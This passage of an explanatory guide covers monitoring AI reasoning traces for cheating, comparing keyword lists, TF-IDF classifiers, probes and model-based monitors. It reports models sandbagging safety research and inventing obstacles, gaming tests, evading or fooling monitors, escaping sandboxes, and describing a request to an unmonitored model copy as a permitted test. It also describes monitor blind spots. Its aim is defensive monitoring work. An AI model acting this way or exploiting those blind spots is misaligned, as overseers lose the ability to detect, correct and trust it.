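where $N$ is the number of traces and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose a trace uses "hack" three times, and 10 of 1,000 traces contain the word. Its score is about 13.8. If the same trace uses "check" 20 times but 950 traces contain that word, "check" scores only about 1.0.

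A simple classifier learns a weight for each word from labelled traces and adds up the weighted scores. A word can be evidence against cheating as well as for it, which an ordinary keyword list doesn't allow. But a word that never appeared in the training traces has no weight, so the classifier ignores it, just as a list would. The classifier may also rely on hundreds of ordinary words whose frequency nobody thinks to track.

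| Monitor | Cost per trace | Labels needed to build it | What a new version can upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Almost none | Few | New words and new meanings |
| TF-IDF classifier | Almost none | Hundreds to tens of thousands | New words, new meanings and shifts in ordinary words |
| Model-based monitor | High | None, or a handful of examples | Private meanings, euphemisms and missing reasoning |
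| Probe | Low, but needs access to activations | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Any change in how the model represents the behaviour |

All four also need a labelled test set for each new version.

### Nine tasks that are hard to judge by reading

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared TF-IDF, three kinds of probe and four monitors built on GPT-5.2, but didn't test a fixed keyword list. They ran most tasks twice, once under familiar conditions and once after changing the subject matter or the source of the training data.

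| Task | Main result, under changed conditions where tested |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop thinking soon? | Probes did well; GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance |
| Will Gemma, told repeatedly that it is wrong, use a command to delete itself? | Two kinds of probe beat every text-based method |
| Will the model later report high or low confidence? | No method worked; the trained ones fell furthest |
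| Does the model agree only to please the user? | TF-IDF lost least; monitors and probes fell to chance |
| Did the model follow a professor's hint? | A probe on the whole trace did best |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Most methods were close to chance |
| Is this trace unusually long or short for its prompt? | GPT-5.2 monitors did well, and one kind of probe matched them |
| How undecided is the model partway through? | Every method did worse than guessing the average |
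| Which sentences should a shortened trace keep? | No method did especially well |

They scored the first seven tasks by multiplying the true-positive rate by the true-negative rate, a measure they took from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The true-positive rate is recall, and the true-negative rate is one minus the false-positive rate, so the score is

$$R\,(1-F).$$

A monitor that flags traces by coin toss scores 0.25. One that flags every trace has perfect recall but scores zero, because it never clears a trace that lacks the behaviour. The score does not depend on how rare the behaviour is, so a monitor with 90% recall and a 3.3% false-positive rate scores 0.87 even if the behaviour is so rare that nearly all the monitor's flags are false.

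On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. The gap was especially large in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop thinking within 100 tokens. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, but under changed conditions the GPT-5.2 monitors predicted "yes" in 93% to 100% of them.

The choice of test cases helps explain this. Every test trace broke off just before the model stated an answer, so it looked nearly finished. But Qwen often writes its answer and then starts checking again. In one trace it checked 13 times without changing the answer. The probes had learned to recognize this habit from 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. One GPT-5.2 monitor output "yes" every time even under familiar conditions, so the change of conditions can't be the only cause.

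Those changed conditions did not include a new model version either. In this task, the test traces stayed the same, and only the training and tuning material changed, from mathematics to subjects such as chemistry and ethics. In other tasks, the researchers tested the methods on a new subject, such as sarcasm instead of moral dilemmas. All the traces within a task came from a single model, either Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B, so the results don't show that word-based classifiers still work when a model's vocabulary changes. TF-IDF was unreliable even across subjects. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.40 in the hint task and almost to zero in the confidence task.

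The count of six out of nine also depends on the choice of tasks, because the researchers looked for ones that a language model can't solve by reading. They acknowledge that most of these tasks don't resemble realistic deployments, where language-model monitors already do well, and they explicitly don't claim that probes or TF-IDF are better for monitoring in general. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which presents five tasks of the same kind, also found that methods trained for a specific task could do well while standard language-model monitors generalised poorly.

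In an early version of the hint task, the hint could point to a wrong answer, and monitors did almost perfectly because they could just check whether the answer was right. Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every hint correct. Anyone who builds a test set for a monitor should look for similar shortcuts, such as cheating traces that are all longer than the honest ones.

### What a new version does to model-based monitors

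A model-based monitor can handle synonyms because it can use the surrounding text, but context helps less when the monitored model gives a familiar word its own meaning. For example, a monitor that interpreted o3's "disclaim" in the usual sense could mistake the honest option in the survey trace for a plan to deny responsibility.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports something close to a direct test across versions. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor traces from both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test environments. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra's traces than on its own for most lengths.

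In a set of impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found Astra's short traces harder to judge than Sol's traces of similar length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating a trace as suspicious, and partly to Astra's wording. Astra often presented a workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. A keyword monitor that relied on "bypass" would miss Astra's newer wording.

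This is decent evidence that a change in wording can weaken a model-based monitor too. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the misses were due to wording. Also, in one half of the comparison, the monitor was reading traces from its own model, which may have given it an advantage there.

A monitor from the same family as the model it checks may also have similar blind spots, according to a warning from the UK AI Security Institute reported by Exame. In the British simulation in which a monitor did worse with the full trace, GPT-6.2 Astra was checking GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A developer who is free to choose should have a model from another family read at least a sample of the traces.

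Replacing the monitor's own model also changes the monitor's version. If a developer upgrades the monitored model and the monitor on the same day, a drop in flags could come from either change. It is better to run the old monitor on the new model's traces first.

### Why a probe needs recalibrating

A simple probe computes a score from a list of activations $h$:

$$s = w\cdot h + b.$$

The probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ stay fixed after the probe is trained. But further training of the monitored model changes how it produces $h$, so similar reasoning may give different numbers.

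Suppose the old model's cheating traces score 2 on average, its honest traces score −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. If every score rises by 3 in the new version, the average honest trace scores 1 and sets off the alarm. The probe still ranks the traces correctly, so raising the threshold to 3 fixes the problem. Suppose instead that the difference between cheating and honest activations now points 60 degrees away from $w$. The gap in average scores shrinks from 4 to 2, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A new threshold can't restore that gap, so the developer has to retrain the probe. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe won't run.

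Ivanova and colleagues found that a fixed threshold can fail when the subject matter changes. In the confidence task, one probe still ranked a positive case above a negative one about 60% of the time, yet its score at the fixed threshold was close to zero. This supports recalibration in general, but doesn't show how much a new version of the model would shift the probe's scores. Published tests of one unchanged probe on successive versions of a reasoning model are hard to find.

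### Drift and deliberate avoidance

A model may also avoid a listed word on purpose. This lowers recall, as drift does, but updating the list is less useful because the model may be able to avoid the new words too.

OpenAI measures this ability as controllability, the share of traces in which a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. Those low scores were reassuring, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher. In the September system card, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The September figures cover several kinds of instruction, not just avoiding keywords.

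A model that can avoid words when instructed to won't necessarily avoid them unprompted. Inc. Russia, describing a later OpenAI study, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. But OpenAI saw cases in which GPT-6 Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace could lead it to shorten the trace disproportionately. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades trace monitoring better in some tests.

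A developer can look for avoidance by running the same prompts with and without a notice that someone monitors the reasoning. Ordinary drift should affect both sets about equally, so if "hack" appears in 40% of cheating traces without the notice and 10% with it, avoidance is the more likely explanation. The developer should identify the cheating traces from the model's actions, since the notice may also change how often the model cheats. The test can't rule avoidance out, because a model may suspect a monitor even when nobody mentions one.

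Neither the notice nor anything else the model reads should name the listed words. If a list ends up in a prompt or in training data, its author can no longer assume that the model uses those words as it otherwise would.

### Traces with little or nothing in them

A keyword monitor can't flag words that the model never wrote. Most of the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often than Sol. In several environments, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

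The gap remained in two environments. In one, Astra answered health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the trace looked independent of it. A word list can't help there either, because the trace contains no suspicious words.

Empty traces limit the recall of any word list. If a model's reasoning trace is empty in 30% of the cases where it cheats, even a perfect list would catch only the other 70%. A developer can track the share of very short traces without labelling anything, and should do so before trying to improve a list.

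In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues identified several causes of less informative traces. A base model that predicts text better can solve more without writing down its reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had found earlier that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which gives companies a reason to prefer short traces.

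A monitor can miss misbehaviour that the reasoning trace doesn't mention. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes their finding that most of these traces contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

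The researchers measured it by comparing Astra's results on matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. This comparison detects the gap whatever Astra's motive. One researcher said they had no evidence of a strategy, and thought Astra might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

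Developers may be able to make traces more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C),$$

which is how much less uncertain a reader is about the output $Y$ after reading the trace $C$. They tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative, for example because training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three.

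The reward needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't directly train the model to satisfy a monitor. It also doesn't require any particular words, so the model's vocabulary could move further from an old word list even as the model became easier for a person or a model-based monitor to follow.

### OpenAI's layers in autumn 2026

By late October, OpenAI's layered monitoring system covered all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its internal use of Codex, according to Business Today. The layers start with probes, followed by reviewer models, investigative agents and human responders. OpenAI had already extended similar monitoring to all tool use by Astra's outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. Published accounts of these layers don't mention a keyword list.

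OpenAI ran the new system on recorded activity from the July incident, in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. In September, the system detected a live case in which a model in training had reached the internet. It sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

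The September case is the better evidence because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it built the new safeguards. Neither result includes a false-positive rate.

OpenAI's adversarial tests are less encouraging. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage during ordinary coding work and hide it from the monitors. A monitor tuned for high recall caught nearly every case when given both the reasoning and the actions. The production system, which assigns each alert a priority based on urgency, sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the highest priority, which pages the security team. In another case, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model while also doing genuine benchmark work, and described the request as a permitted test. A specialised monitor with access to the full record didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag.

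A smaller developer can use the same order of layers at a smaller scale. The layers are useful because the monitors check different things and somebody is available to act on an alert.

### Maintaining a word list

A developer should recheck a word list when any of the following happens:

- The model changes, even if only one stage of training is new.
- The provider, sampling settings, system prompt or tools change.
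- Users bring new kinds of task or write in new languages.
- Trace length, the share of empty traces or the hit rate of one entry moves further than it did between repeated runs of the old version.
- Another monitor or a person finds a case that the list missed.

The recheck starts with the counts that need no labels, because a sudden rise in empty traces or a change of provider may explain the problem. The developer then labels fresh traces, including some that the list didn't flag. A developer with no suitable test tasks could start with the release from *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and code for the $R(1-F)$ score. These tasks shouldn't be the only test, because models trained after the release may have seen them.

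A list is much easier to recheck if its author wrote down how it was supposed to work. This invented record shows the minimum.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Changes a test so that wrong code passes |
| Model and conditions | Version 4.1, one named provider, temperature 0.7, English coding tasks |
| Source of the entries | 600 raw traces from version 4.0, collected in May |
| Matching rule | "hack" at the start of a word, in any capitalisation; one hit is enough |
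| Reason for each entry | "hack": found in 31 cheating traces and 4 honest ones |
| Test result | 45 of 50 cheating traces flagged; 19 of 950 honest traces flagged |
| Trace length | Median of 6,000 tokens; 2% of traces nearly empty |
| Known misses | Plans that use only "skip" or "stub" |
| Minimum acceptable recall | 75% |
| Next check | Before version 4.2 goes into service |

The counts are more useful than the percentages because they let the next person work out how certain the result was. The known misses are also worth keeping, since they are the first words to try if recall falls.

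New entries need testing on traces that nobody used to choose them. Suppose a list catches 45 of 100 cheating traces, and the developer reads the 55 misses and adds words that catch 40 of them. Recall on those 100 traces is now 85%, but some of the new words may fit only those traces. On a fresh sample, recall might be 65%, which is better than the original 45% but below the minimum in the record.

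An entry should come off the list when it matches honest traces about as often as cheating ones. An entry that has stopped matching does little harm, and a later version of the model may use the word again. Words whose meaning has changed are harder to find by comparing match rates, because someone usually has to read them in context.

Developers should stop using the whole list as an alarm if recall is clearly below the minimum and an update doesn't restore it on fresh traces, if most of the cheating leaves no evidence in the trace, or if training has penalised the listed words. They shouldn't treat a low number of flags as evidence of good behaviour until they have tested the list on the current version of the model. The old list and its record are worth archiving because they remain valid for the old version's traces.

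### Where keywords remain useful

Keywords are useful for triage, which means deciding what a more expensive monitor should read first. They are less suited to deciding what it reads at all. Suppose a list catches 45% of cheating traces and a model-based monitor catches 90% of those it reads. If the second monitor reads only what the list flags, and its recall is the same on those traces, the two together catch about 40%. If it reads everything and the list runs beside it, they could catch

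$$1-(1-0.45)(1-0.90)=94.5\%.$$

That figure assumes the two monitors' misses are unrelated. But both monitors fail on an empty trace, so the true figure would probably be lower. A developer who can't run the model-based monitor on every trace should at least run it on a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Keywords are also good for searching old traces. After an incident, an investigator may know the exact file name, command or odd phrase involved and want every trace that contains it. A text search can scan an archive quickly and won't miss an exact match. Drift matters less here because the investigator takes the words from the incident itself. For tricks that require a particular string in the code, such as `SkipTest`, searching the model's actions works even if its reasoning is empty.

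Keywords can also help to audit a model-based monitor. If a trace contains "let's hack" and the monitor did not flag it, either the phrase was harmless or the monitor made a mistake. A person can read a few dozen such traces in an afternoon and find any mistakes among them, which a review of only the flagged traces would miss.
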